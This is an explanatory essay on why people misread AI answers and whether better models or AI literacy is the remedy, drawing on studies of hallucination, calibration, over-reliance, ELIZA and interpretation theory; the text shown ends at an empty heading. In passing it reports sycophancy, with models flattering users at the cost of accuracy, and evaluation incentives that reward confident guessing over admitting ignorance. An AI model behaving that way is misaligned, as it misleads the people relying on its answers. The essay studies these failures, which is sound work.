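# AI literacy or better models: how to stop people misreading what AI systems say

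## What it means to misread an AI answer, and the two kinds of remedy

People misread an AI answer when they draw a belief or decision from it that the answer and the reliability of the system behind it do not support. A lawyer who copies an invented court case into a brief has misread an answer, and so has a patient who dismisses a correct warning about a drug. Most of the systems involved are large language models (LLMs), which learn from vast amounts of text how to continue a passage and power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some people would reduce misreading mainly by changing the model and its interface, and others mainly by teaching users to read its output critically. There is also an argument that readers will always have to do some of the interpretation themselves, however good the model is.

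### Why fluent text can be false

An LLM learns in two stages. During pre-training, it adjusts its internal settings until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text. During fine-tuning, its developers train it to be more helpful, typically by rewarding replies that human raters prefer. The finished system writes each reply one token at a time, adding tokens that plausibly continue the text so far. On its own, the model has no step for checking claims against the world. A made-up citation therefore appears in the same confident prose as a real one, as Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev point out in *A practical risk framework for large language model use* (2026), a guide for life scientists. These confident fabrications are usually called hallucinations.

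A language model can write a grammatical sentence that states a false fact. It learns spelling and sentence structure well because their patterns recur throughout the training text, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove for a simplified setting that the hallucination rate after pre-training should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong, even if every sentence it learned from was true. It should rarely get a national capital wrong, because capitals appear so often. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives an example in which a widely used chatbot gave three different titles for Kalai's doctoral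 dissertation, all of them wrong.

Later training removes many such errors, but most of the tests developers use to compare models encourage guessing, because they score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. In one comparison that Kalai and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question on a factual test and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer more often and made far fewer errors. Web search and similar tools help, though a system can find the right source and then misreport it. Sharpton and colleagues conclude that tools change where checking is needed but do not remove the need for it.

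The wording of an AI answer gives only a faint sign that the answer is a guess, according to *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models (models that anyone can download), asking each question once in full and once with a key detail missing. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% carried no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones, 64% against 40%. But a judge who saw one right and one wrong answer and went by the wording alone would pick out the wrong one only 56% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. The researchers ran the models with their reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting, and the strongest commercial systems may do better.

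An AI system often has more information about its own reliability than its answers show. On multiple-choice questions, the probability that an LLM internally assigns to its chosen answer tracks fairly well how often the answer is right. This match between confidence and accuracy is called calibration. When a well-calibrated source is 80% confident, it is right about 80% of the time. Chat users normally don't see these probabilities. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all old models by now, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People's estimates were too high, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

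### Three misreadings

Accepting a wrong answer is over-reliance. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, mention lawyers who filed a brief containing six court cases that an LLM had made up. They treat over-reliance as a behavior and trust as a feeling. A programmer may distrust a chatbot and still use its code because a deadline is close. One common cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine did not flag. Another is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the cost of accuracy. For example, someone who asks a model whether her theory holds up may get a better-worded version of the theory instead of an assessment.

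Under-reliance is the opposite failure, in which a reader rejects a correct answer or misses it in the reply. People who overrate their own ability are prone to it, and so are people who remember the last time the AI was wrong. It is easy to overlook because a person who ignores good advice usually ends up where she would have been without it.

The remaining misreading is to take a tentative answer as settled. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed bilingual participants hard geography questions, such as "What is the capital of Kiribati?", with the opening words of an AI reply, such as "I think it's...". Participants said whether they would rely on the reply or look the answer up. Hedges lowered reliance, but participants sometimes ignored them, and the same people ignored them more in Japanese than in English. Japanese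 speakers routinely hedge more, which may be why a hedge carries less weight in Japanese.

A count of errors can miss this kind of misreading. Suppose the chatbot tentatively offers Tarawa, and the reader writes it down as fact. Tarawa is right, but she has treated a guess as knowledge and will presumably do the same with the next one. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research review by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, describes two ways of grading a reader. One is by outcome, or whether the answer she accepted was right. The other is by strategy, or whether accepting it was sensible given what she could expect of the machine. In an example taken from earlier work by Fok and Weld, a person who is right 60% of the time defers to a system that is right 99.999% of the time and happens to hit its one rare error. Deferring was the right strategy even though the outcome was wrong.

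Most studies grade by outcome, because it is far easier. On that definition, appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

### The model, the screen and the reader

Ibrahim and colleagues group the causes of over-reliance by whether they come from the model, the user or the design of the surrounding system. Model causes include sycophancy and confident phrasing. User causes include limited time, little experience and the ordinary biases of human judgement. Design causes include the explanations the system provides and how much effort a user must make before accepting an answer.

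One kind of remedy is model-side engineering, which changes how the model behaves, for example by training it to state doubt or to flatter less. The other is teaching AI literacy, the knowledge and skills a person needs to use AI systems and judge what they produce. Interface design belongs partly to each kind. It changes what surrounds the answer on the screen, for example by adding a warning, a list of sources or a mark of confidence. The maker builds it and can give it to every user overnight, as with a new model. But a confidence mark, like a lesson, only works if the reader notices it and understands what it means.

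The behavioural science terms "nudge" and "boost" cut across this division. A nudge, such as a pale orange background behind doubtful sentences, steers people by changing how a choice is presented, without restricting them. A boost builds a person's own competence to judge, for instance by having her practise on answers and then showing her the errors. Both can be delivered on a screen. The practical difference should appear when the screen changes, since a nudge stops working once the orange disappears, whereas a boost, if it worked at all, still helps the reader when she uses another chatbot.

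### Two rates, and why one is not enough

Any of these remedies needs to be tested. The basic test measures under-reliance, the share of right answers that readers fail to accept, and over-reliance, the share of wrong answers that they accept.

Acceptance of right answers and acceptance of wrong ones need to be reported together, because a reader who believes everything scores perfectly on the first and a reader who believes nothing scores perfectly on the second. If a researcher reports only that a new warning cut over-reliance by a third, the warning may simply have made people distrust all the AI's answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reports both measures. When the experimenters, who knew the truth, attached hedges to exactly the wrong answers, acceptance of those answers fell from 59% to 34% while acceptance of right ones barely changed, so the hedges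 had not simply made people distrust everything. When the model's own uncertainty estimate triggered the hedges, about three in ten were attached to right answers, and acceptance of right answers seemed to drop too, although that drop could be chance.

Both rates have weaknesses. A reader who already knew the answer counts as accepting the machine's answer even though she didn't rely on it, so some researchers count only the cases in which people switch to the machine's answer. LLM replies are also often only partly right, and neither rate covers those. Finally, the rates depend heavily on the questions. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones because the researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong.

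Signal detection theory, a standard tool of psychology usually credited to Green and Swets (1966), converts the pair of rates into two more informative quantities, sensitivity and response bias. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied the theory to people who oversee AI, and *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) built on that work to model how people take AI advice. The theory assumes that every answer seems sound to the reader to some degree, and that she accepts any answer above a personal cut-off. Right answers tend to seem sounder than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity is how far apart the groups are for her, and therefore how well she tells right answers from wrong ones. Response bias is where she sets the cut-off, and therefore how ready she is to accept answers in general.

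Sensitivity and response bias have short formulas if both groups form bell curves of equal width. H is the share of right answers the reader accepts, F is the share of wrong answers the reader accepts, and z converts a share into a distance along the bell curve (50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28). Sensitivity is then d′ = z(H) − z(F), and response bias is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. A d′ of zero means the reader cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. A reader with a negative c leans towards accepting answers, and one with a positive c leans towards rejecting them. According to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), neither accuracy nor agreement with the machine will reveal a moved cut-off, because two designs can leave people equally accurate while changing which kind of mistake they make.

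### One hundred answers

This example, with invented figures, shows how the remedies differ. An AI system gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong. A reader accepts 90% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones, so she ends up with 72 right answers and 16 errors. The table compares these results with those she would get after various changes.

| Invented case | Accepts of right / wrong | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Errors among accepted answers |
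|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% / 80% | 72 | 16 | 8 | 18% |
| A general warning | 75% / 65% | 60 | 13 | 20 | 18% |
| A skill at catching errors | 90% / 50% | 72 | 10 | 8 | 12% |
| A model with half the errors | 90% / 80% | 81 | 8 | 9 | 9% |
| The better model, trusted more | 98% / 95% | 88 | 9.5 | 2 | 10% |

The warning makes her accept fewer answers, both right and wrong. She avoids three errors but rejects twelve more right answers, and the answers she still accepts are about as unreliable as before. That trade is worthwhile only if accepting an error harms her more than four times as much as accepting a right answer helps her, which may be true for drug doses but surely isn't for pub quizzes. In signal detection terms, her cut-off has moved and her sensitivity (d′) has fallen from 0.44 to 0.29. If only her cut-off had moved, and she still accepted 75% of right answers,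 she would have accepted about 59% of wrong ones, so equal drops in both percentages are slightly worse than a change of cut-off alone.

Learning the skill, by contrast, lets her keep all 72 right answers while accepting six fewer errors, and her d′ rises to 1.28. Halving the model's errors does better still in this table and requires nothing of the reader, but the better result is due only to the numbers chosen. A course that got her down to accepting 40% of wrong answers would also leave her with eight errors.

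In the last row, the remedies begin to interfere with each other. A reader who notices that the model has improved may check less, and the remaining errors may also be harder to spot. If she now accepts 95% of the wrong answers, she accepts 9.5 errors, compared with eight at her old acceptance rate, and loses part of the benefit of the better model. Greater trust would presumably also raise her acceptance of right answers, here to 98%, which adds about seven right answers. Checking less therefore leaves her better off overall, unless accepting an error does nearly five times as much harm as accepting a right answer does good.

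Berger and colleagues reach the same conclusion more generally. When an AI is more accurate than a person, accepting its advice more readily helps, and it can help even someone who is poor at telling good advice from bad. In one of their datasets, people detected fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy and the AI with 87%, so they would have done better to copy the AI every time. If the accuracies were reversed, copying it would lower their accuracy from 87% to 51%. A reader therefore has to know whether she or the AI is more accurate before she can choose a sensible cut-off for accepting its answers.

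## The positions: change the machine or teach the user

### ELIZA and the secretary

Both remedies are older than LLMs. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in English. Many people call it the first chatbot, but according to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), Weizenbaum meant it as a platform for research into human-machine conversation. Its best-known version, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's words into questions.

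*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explained how the program produced its replies. It scanned each sentence for a keyword such as "you" and used a template attached to that keyword to split the sentence. "It seems that you hate me" became four pieces: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". Another rule discarded the opening and put "hate" into a stock phrase, which produced "What makes you think I hate you". If the program found no keyword, it printed an empty remark or reused something from earlier. None of this required information about what hating is. Having the program play a therapist hid this lack of knowledge, because a therapist who hears about a boat trip and replies "Tell me about boats" seems to have a reason for asking.

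The 1966 paper opened with an early form of the case for AI literacy, the hope that people will stop overrating a machine once they are shown how it works. Once someone explains a program in plain language, Weizenbaum wrote, "its magic crumbles away", and the observer thinks he could have written it himself. A year later, *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967) reported a case that was hard to reconcile with that hope. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine. One day she asked to try it, typed a few sentences, and then asked him to leave the room.

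Berry and Ciston (2024), in *Weizenbaum's secretary*, compare Weizenbaum's two accounts of the story about his secretary. In 1967 he used it to show how well the program kept up its illusion. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he told the story with hardly any change to the facts, but used it to warn that a short session with a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Later writers often confuse the secretary with the "young lady" whose conversation with ELIZA Weizenbaum published. Berry and Ciston found archive drafts of that conversation that differ from the published version.

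The story is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The secretary may just not have wanted her boss to read what she was typing, which doesn't require believing that the machine was listening. Weizenbaum also told new users to pretend that they were talking to a psychiatrist. And she doesn't end up believing anything false in either version of the story. At most, the story shows that a person can know what a program is and still confide in it.

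Weizenbaum thought the user supplies most of the illusion by reading a purpose into odd replies, until she has to make so many excuses for the program that the illusion collapses. But he also admitted that one of his main aims for DOCTOR was to keep the conversation going, even if that meant concealing the program's misunderstandings. A version that printed "no keyword found" would have been a worse therapist, but users would have found it much easier to interpret correctly.

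### Lessons from older machines

Engineers and psychologists who studied factories and cockpits encountered the same problem. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the jobs they could not automate, typically watching for rare faults and taking over when one occurs. People are bad at watching a machine that almost never fails, and they lose their skill at running the process by hand without practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

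Her argument counts against the hope that better models will make teaching unnecessary, because a model that errs once in a thousand answers gives its readers almost no practice in catching errors. The analogy is limited, though, because somebody has to step in when a chemical plant fails, whereas many chatbot errors are harmless even if nobody notices them.

Parasuraman and Riley's "Humans and Automation" (1997) supplied the standard vocabulary. Ibrahim and colleagues build on two of its terms, "misuse" for over-reliance on a machine and "disuse" for under-reliance. Parasuraman and Riley also described "abuse", in which designers or managers automate a task without regard for the effect on the people who must work with the machine. If a law firm required its juniors to research cases with a chatbot and gave them no time to look the cases up, that would be abuse, and the firm would be partly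 responsible for the juniors' over-reliance.

Occupational safety specialists rank remedies using the hierarchy of controls. The table applies it to factory noise and, by analogy, to AI answers.

| Control, strongest first | Against a noisy machine | Against misread AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop the noisy process | Keep the chatbot out of the task |
| Substitution | Buy a quieter machine | Use a more accurate model |
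| Engineering controls | Enclose the machine | Have software confirm that each cited case exists |
| Administrative controls | Train staff, put up warnings | Train readers, display warnings |
| Protective equipment | Hand out ear defenders | Leave each reader to check each answer |

Training ranks low because it works only if every worker does the right thing every time. An enclosure around a machine also protects workers who are tired or new. By this reasoning, a company should fix the model before it trains anyone to use it.

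The hierarchy of controls favours engineering over training by default, but it doesn't settle the matter. A factory that removes noise loses only money, because nobody wants the noise. But keeping a chatbot out of a task removes its right answers along with its errors.

### The case for changing the machine

Ibrahim and colleagues make the fullest case for engineering. They want developers to treat measuring and reducing over-reliance as a central part of building and releasing LLMs. One reason they give is that the problem starts in training, where human raters often prefer answers that sound confident, whether or not the answers are right. Training on those preferences rewards confidence, and teaching the user doesn't change that. Developers could instead change the reward to penalize unwarranted certainty. They could also require an extra click at important decisions, state the model's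 limits at the start, or remove the word-by-word typing effect that makes the program seem like a person.

They put measurement first because the older methods don't suit chatbots. In a typical older experiment, a person answers a question, sees the machine's advice and then answers again. If the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the "weight of advice", the fraction of the distance towards the advice that the person moves. If someone first guesses 100, is advised 200 and settles on 150, the weight is 0.5. A conversation has no single point at which the user receives the advice. The model's replies may contain arguments for both options, and the user may accept an argument but reject the recommendation.

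Ibrahim and colleagues propose instead that a user over-relies if she relies on the model and doesn't achieve what she wanted. This definition lets researchers study tasks with no answer key, such as career advice and essay writing. But it still judges reliance by its outcome, so it can count sensible trust as over-reliance.

Ibrahim and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that over-reliance is not a great problem because the known cases are isolated. They reply that nobody has had good tools for finding the rest. That lack of tools is a good reason to measure over-reliance, but it is weak evidence that the problem is large. The second objection is that the problem will disappear as AI improves. They answer, much like Bainbridge, that a capable system's mistakes are more convincing. The third is that only institutions and education can help. They accept that these matter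 but expect diminishing returns from education when the product itself encourages over-reliance.

They see a role for teaching but claim it isn't enough on its own. They would like someone to translate test scores into plain summaries, because hardly anyone knows what a score of 85% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, means for an everyday question.

Some critics would change the chat format as well as the model's tone. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) calls for a stronger focus on AI systems that people do not use through conversation. OpenAI chose the chat format when it launched ChatGPT in 2022 and, according to *The Limits of Computation*, has not yet fully explained why.

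The format can mislead professional journalists. In January 2026, during the scandal over sexualised images made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, several large news outlets reported that Grok had apologised or that xAI was fixing its safeguards. xAI had issued no such statement. Ball (2026) explains in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* that a user had asked Grok to write a "heartfelt apology". Reuters apparently took the result for a company statement, and other outlets adapted its story.

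These newsrooms had specialist technology reporters who presumably knew what a chatbot was, but they still treated a letter signed "Sincerely, Grok" as news from someone who had investigated. One agency's mistake probably explains most of the headlines, so this is closer to one misreading than to many. Even so, it is hard to imagine the same mistake if the text had appeared in a box labelled "sample apology written at a user's request".

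### The case for teaching the user

The cognitive scientist Olivia Guest and her colleagues hold the strongest literacy position, according to *I know very well, but all the same…*, a blog post from 4TU.Ethics, an ethics centre shared by four Dutch universities. Their "Critical AI Literacies" begin by rejecting the technology industry's hype. In *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia* (2025), they urge universities to counter the industry's marketing and to protect expertise and critical thinking.

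This goes much further than teaching people to spot a false citation. A reader who is literate in this sense can ask what a company means when it advertises a model that "reasons", who gains if she believes it, and whether she needs the product at all. Angelis (2026) makes the same distinction in *Students need critical AI literacy*, where he finds the University of Pittsburgh's official idea of literacy too confined to functional use. Besides learning to get better summaries from a chatbot, as they might in a functional course, students in a critical course would consider what they lose by not reading the original.

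Other advocates have a narrower and more practical aim. *Generative AI in psychiatric education* argues that telling trainee psychiatrists to "be careful" is not enough. It says they should learn how LLMs work and typically fail, practise comparing AI answers with authoritative sources, and learn to recognise when they shouldn't use AI at all. This kind of course is easier to test than one in critical literacy, because a researcher can check whether its graduates accept fewer wrong answers, while it is harder to say what result would show that a critical literacy course had failed.

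The best general argument for teaching predates chatbots. In "Nudging and Boosting" (2017), Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff argued that a nudge works well only if its designer knows what people want and wants them to have it. Otherwise a boost is safer, because it teaches a skill that people can use for their own purposes. But they thought a nudge would probably be more efficient where people lack the ability or motivation to learn.

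Their worry fits chatbots well, because the company that decides whether to show a warning also sells the subscription and can remove the warning in the next update. Defenders of nudges, following Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, would answer that every screen design influences users, so companies may as well choose designs that help them. They could also say that a good default protects the many users who will never take a course.

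Boosts are also limited because a short course can more easily teach people when to be suspicious than what is true. Anyone can learn in an hour that chatbots invent references, but knowing whether a particular claim about two drugs is true takes years of pharmacology. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, say that people without expertise can still ask for primary sources, for the strongest opposing arguments, or for a statement of where experts disagree. But they will find it harder to tell whether those precautions have worked, since a reference may exist but not support the claim.

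### Knowing better and doing it anyway

The 4TU.Ethics post praises Guest and colleagues only to argue that even the best literacy addresses the wrong problem. Its title is a phrase the French psychoanalyst Octave Mannoni used for people who hold on to a belief they know to be false. The secretary knew that ELIZA was a program, but that didn't stop her. On this view, knowledge is necessary but cannot protect people, because the trouble often lies in what they want. In *The Subject of AI*, Black and Johanssen (2025) similarly argue that a confused exchange between a user and a chatbot reveals how human desire works, where other critics would see only another inaccuracy.

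Habit is another possible explanation, and it doesn't require a longing for company. Beetham, in *Gods, slaves and playmates*, quotes the cognitive scientist Gabriella Airenti, who wrote in 2015 that people bring their habits of taking turns in conversation to machines, "while being fully aware that they are not human". Once a machine becomes a conversation partner, people who have spent their lives talking to other people may start to attribute beliefs and intentions to it.

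The two explanations imply different remedies. If the chat format sets off an old habit, a different format should help, and the engineers are right. If people want to be heard or agreed with, they will look for a product that gives them that. Something like this happened in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model known for its flattery, with the less flattering GPT-5. Many users protested, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. Some of the complaints were about usage limits and the quality of the answers, but many people said they missed the old model's warmth. This desire is therefore a problem for engineers as well as teachers, because a company that makes its model less pleasing may lose customers to one that doesn't.

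However, the post asks about harmful attachment, and much misreading has nothing to do with attachment. A lawyer who unknowingly files an invented case would have wanted to find out in time, and a lesson on checking citations could have saved him. The argument from desire is strongest when the user hopes for a particular answer, such as praise for her business plan, and a sycophantic model gives it to her.

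A psychiatric case is better evidence than the secretary that understanding is not always enough. In *AI literacy is a deflection of responsibility*, Jutla (2026) responds to a report by Pierre and colleagues about a woman who developed psychosis associated with her use of a chatbot. The report suggested better AI literacy as one possible form of prevention, but Jutla points out that it also described the patient as having extensive experience with LLMs and a firm understanding of how they work. Her case is a counterexample to the idea that understanding the technology keeps people safe from it, but it cannot show that literacy is useless, because no one writes case reports about people whose knowledge kept them well.

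### Blame, and the makers' own courses

Jutla, a psychiatrist, also objects that calling users illiterate unfairly blames them for treating a chatbot as an oracle, when the marketing invites them to do so and the company profits when they do. AI companies chose a conversational interface after decades of research had shown how strongly it suggests a mind on the other side. They then promoted their products in extravagant terms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using ChatGPT to talking to a PhD-level expert in any field. Jutla likens the focus on users to commercial gambling, where the industry succeeded in shifting the attention of research and policy from its own practices to "problem gamblers".

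The usual reply is that makers cannot foresee every use. The same sentence about a drug dose may go to a pharmacist writing an exam question and to a parent with a sick child, and only they know how they will use it. Ibrahim and colleagues favour engineering but acknowledge that what counts as a good answer varies with the task. Some writers also object to the idea that responsibility harms the user. *The intellectual bankruptcy of anti-AI academic alarmism*, a rebuttal of academics who oppose AI in teaching, argues that treating students' responsibility as a "perverse" burden undermines their agency and critical thinking.

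The reply is a valid defense only for surprising uses. Lawyers asking chatbots for cases and patients asking about symptoms are common uses, and everybody in the industry now knows about them. The reply also fits poorly with the advertising, since a company that sells an expert in everything can hardly claim that it did not expect questions about medicine.

AI companies have also started teaching people to use AI. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, offers a free course called *AI Fluency* (2025), developed with two academics, Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller. The course covers delegation (deciding what to hand to the AI), description (telling it what you want), discernment (judging what it produces) and diligence (taking responsibility for the result). OpenAI runs the OpenAI Academy. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a trade union, announced a national training academy for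 teachers, funded with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The companies have a commercial interest in AI literacy. A teacher who learns on a company's product may keep using it and introduce it to her students. The companies would also benefit if the public came to see checking a model's answers as the user's job. But they know more than anyone about how their models fail, and a customer misled by an invented citation may cancel her subscription.

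Discernment is the skill readers need, and a company's conflict of interest doesn't make its lessons false, but it probably affects what they leave out. The company is unlikely to teach the refusal that Guest and colleagues have in mind, or to spend much time on the design choices that make its own product persuasive. An independent trial could test whether graduates reject more wrong answers without also rejecting more right ones, and this would be better evidence about the course than speculation about motives.

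### Sharing the responsibility

Some researchers want to teach users through the product's design. Bhat and Long, at Northwestern University, argue that simulated typing, an affirming tone and similar design choices mislead people about whether the system understands them. They call this "affective misinformation" and propose "AI literacy-first design", which includes features that counter the impression that the system is a caring person. The maker would still have to build these features and accept a less charming product.

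Germani and Spitale divide the responsibility among developers, institutions, users and society. In their example, a user asks a model to "demonstrate" that a treatment works, requests references, and presents the result as an objective review. The user is at fault for asking a loaded question and not checking the answer. The developer is at fault if the model goes along with the question and misrepresents its sources. An institution is also at fault if it lets the review influence important decisions without verifying it, and any of the three could have prevented the failure.

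Dividing responsibility this way can give each party an excuse to blame the others. Germani and Spitale insist that sharing responsibility does not dilute it or make it equal, and that each party answers for the part it controls. Users control their prompts, for example, but no prompt can repair biased training data. They also object to excessive admiration for clever prompters, because it draws effort away from the subject knowledge people need to judge an answer.

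Their most practical suggestion is that when users lack that knowledge, more of the burden should fall on system design, through visible sources and built-in ways to verify answers. The pharmacist can check a dose from memory, so the maker has less responsibility to help her than to help the parent. But a chatbot usually can't reliably tell which of them is typing. To follow the suggestion, a maker would have to design the answer for the parent, even if that makes the pharmacist somewhat impatient.

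## Why some interpretation always stays with the reader

Even if a chatbot could tell the pharmacist from the parent, each of them would still have to work out what its answer meant and what to do about it. Several philosophers have given reasons to think that no improvement in the model would spare readers this work. Put together, the reasons form an argument:

1. What a sentence conveys depends on its context and on inferences the reader makes.
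2. Readers bring their own assumptions to a sentence, and these differ.
3. General principles don't determine how they apply to particular cases, so no set of rules for the model can guarantee that readers will understand it.
4. The maker of a model doesn't know each reader's stakes, meaning what she will do with an answer and what a mistake would cost her.

Therefore some interpretation stays with the reader, however good the model is.

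Premises 1 and 2 would be enough to show that people currently interpret what they read. Premises 3 and 4 rule out ending this by writing better rules for the model or by fitting each answer to its reader.

### What a sentence leaves unsaid

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of how people convey more than they say. In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), he imagined a teacher writing a reference for a pupil who wants a job in philosophy. The teacher writes only that the pupil's English is excellent and that he came to tutorials regularly. The employer reasons that the teacher knows the pupil's philosophical work and knows she wants to hear about it, so he must have a reason for leaving it out. She concludes that the pupil is no good at philosophy. Grice called such an unstated message an implicature. The employer can work it out only if she assumes that the teacher is cooperating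 with her, which means roughly that he gives enough information, believes what he writes, sticks to the point and is clear.

People who read chatbot answers make the same assumption. Suppose a hiker asks whether a mountain path is open in April, and a chatbot replies that it is popular in spring. He will conclude that the path is open, because otherwise its popularity would be irrelevant. If the path is closed until May, his conclusion is wrong even though the chatbot's reply was true.

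Two phrases can also express nearly the same probability and still convey different things. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues ran eight experiments with 4,150 people for *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*. In one of them, 481 British residents read forecasts that called an outcome either "unlikely" or "a small possibility". On average, they took "unlikely" to mean a 24% chance and "a small possibility" to mean a 19% chance. Yet 48% thought a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" was disagreeing with other scientists, compared with 22% for "a small possibility". The researchers suggest this is because people often say "unlikely" to contradict someone who sounds too sure.

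The participants had to imagine a round-table discussion, which may have made them think of disagreement. But when the researchers used newspaper headlines instead, readers still thought fewer scientists would agree with an "unlikely" forecast. The gap was large for a temperature forecast and small for a rainfall forecast.

Writers can block the implicatures they foresee. Grice pointed out that a speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a few words, and developers could train a model to add "I don't know whether the path is open." Sentences also differ greatly in how much the reader has to infer. She must infer the whole answer from "the path is popular in spring" but almost nothing from "Paris is the capital of France." So premise 1 is true, but it matters very little for many plain factual answers.

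Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues went further in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), arguing that readers supply any coherence in a language model's text. People understand each other partly by guessing what the other person knows and intends, but Bender and colleagues argued that a language model has no intention to communicate anything. The paper came out before ChatGPT, and researchers still disagree about how much today's models represent the world or the person they are answering.

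The argument holds whoever is right about this, because the letter Grice's employer had to interpret was written by a human being. But Bender and colleagues identify an extra risk. If a park ranger had told the hiker that the path was popular in spring, he could have asked himself what she meant, and the question would have had an answer. With a chatbot, his inference is only as reliable as the training that made its replies resemble those of a cooperative speaker. Because that training usually works, its failures are harder to notice.

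### What the reader brings

Hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, grew out of the study of the Bible, the law and the classics. Its best-known modern thinker, Hans-Georg Gadamer, argued in *Truth and Method* (1960) that nobody reads without presuppositions. He called them prejudices but didn't mean this as an insult. A reader needs some idea of what kind of text she is reading before she can understand any of it, and the text may then correct that idea. Gadamer described understanding as a "fusion of horizons", in which the reader's outlook meets the text's and changes.

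*Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (Razeghi, 2026) applies these ideas to LLMs. It calls their outputs "interpretive proposals", which guide action only once a person has interpreted and adopted them. The corresponding failure, "interpretive misplacement", occurs when a reader treats a fluent answer as the settled meaning of something even though the answer doesn't state its sources, scope or values, show other defensible readings, or point to the passages that support it.

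Razeghi calls the smoothing over of legal disagreement "hermeneutic flattening", and a famous puzzle from legal philosophy shows what he means. A rule bans vehicles from a park, and a group of veterans wants to put a wartime truck on a pedestal there as a memorial. A judge who goes by the ordinary meaning of the words may keep the truck out because it is a vehicle, while one who goes by the rule's purpose may allow it because a truck that cannot move endangers nobody. If the veterans ask a chatbot and it replies that the rule forbids their memorial, they may give up, unaware that they had a good case. The chatbot didn't invent anything, and a fact-checker would probably pass its answer.

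Readers of AI text may also have less context than readers of other text. A newspaper reader knows roughly who wrote the paper, when, and for whom, and can adjust for its politics. Razeghi cites Maciag, who argues that artificial text changes or even removes the context readers normally rely on. Readers then have to supply their own assumptions about where the answer came from.

The paper by Razeghi, a computer scientist, offers concepts and design proposals but no new experiments. Gadamer was thinking of texts that people have argued over for centuries. His account presumably also covers train timetables, since a reader has to know what a timetable is, but most people read those correctly. Premise 2 therefore leaves open how often different assumptions lead to different beliefs, and only experiments can settle that.

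### Rules that need applying

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) argues that a principle can be perfectly clear and still leave open what it requires in a particular case. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule banning vehicles from a park. The rule obviously covers cars, but rereading it doesn't settle whether it also covers bicycles and roller skates. A developer who trained a model to "never mislead the reader" would face the same problem. That principle might require a chatbot to mention every doubt, which would bury the answer, or only the serious doubts, and then someone has to decide which doubts are serious.

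The same problem appears in the data developers use for training. Much of it consists of pairs of answers, labelled to show which one a rater preferred. Razeghi draws on a study by Buyl and colleagues, who checked whether the developer's stated principles settled which answer was better. In a large share of cases, the principles conflicted or had no bearing on the choice, so raters had to use their own judgement. Raters sometimes disagreed even when all the principles favoured the same answer. Because the label records only the preferred answer, nobody can tell from it which principle was overridden.

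Premise 3 supports the conclusion less than it seems to. It shows that someone has to use judgement, but that could be the rater or, in effect, the model. A well-trained model might apply "never mislead" sensibly in nearly every conversation, much as a good judge applies a vague statute. The premise also raises a problem for teaching. "Check anything important" is as general as "never mislead", so a student who has memorised it still has to decide whether a given answer is important.

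### Stakes the maker cannot see

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a Stanford University survey by Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), describes LLM users with different goals, expertise and cultural backgrounds. They include students doing homework, professionals drafting reports, people looking for help with their mental health, and non-native speakers translating text. LLM output also affects people who never typed a question, such as patients whose doctor takes notes with an LLM.

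Premise 4 is true of current products but could become less so. A user can tell the chatbot what is at stake, and a chatbot that stores earlier conversations may already have that information. But the user may not realise which details matter, or may not want to tell a company about an illness. The stakes can also change after the conversation. A father who asks about fevers out of curiosity may remember the answer a month later, when his daughter has a fever.

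### What people take "very likely" to mean

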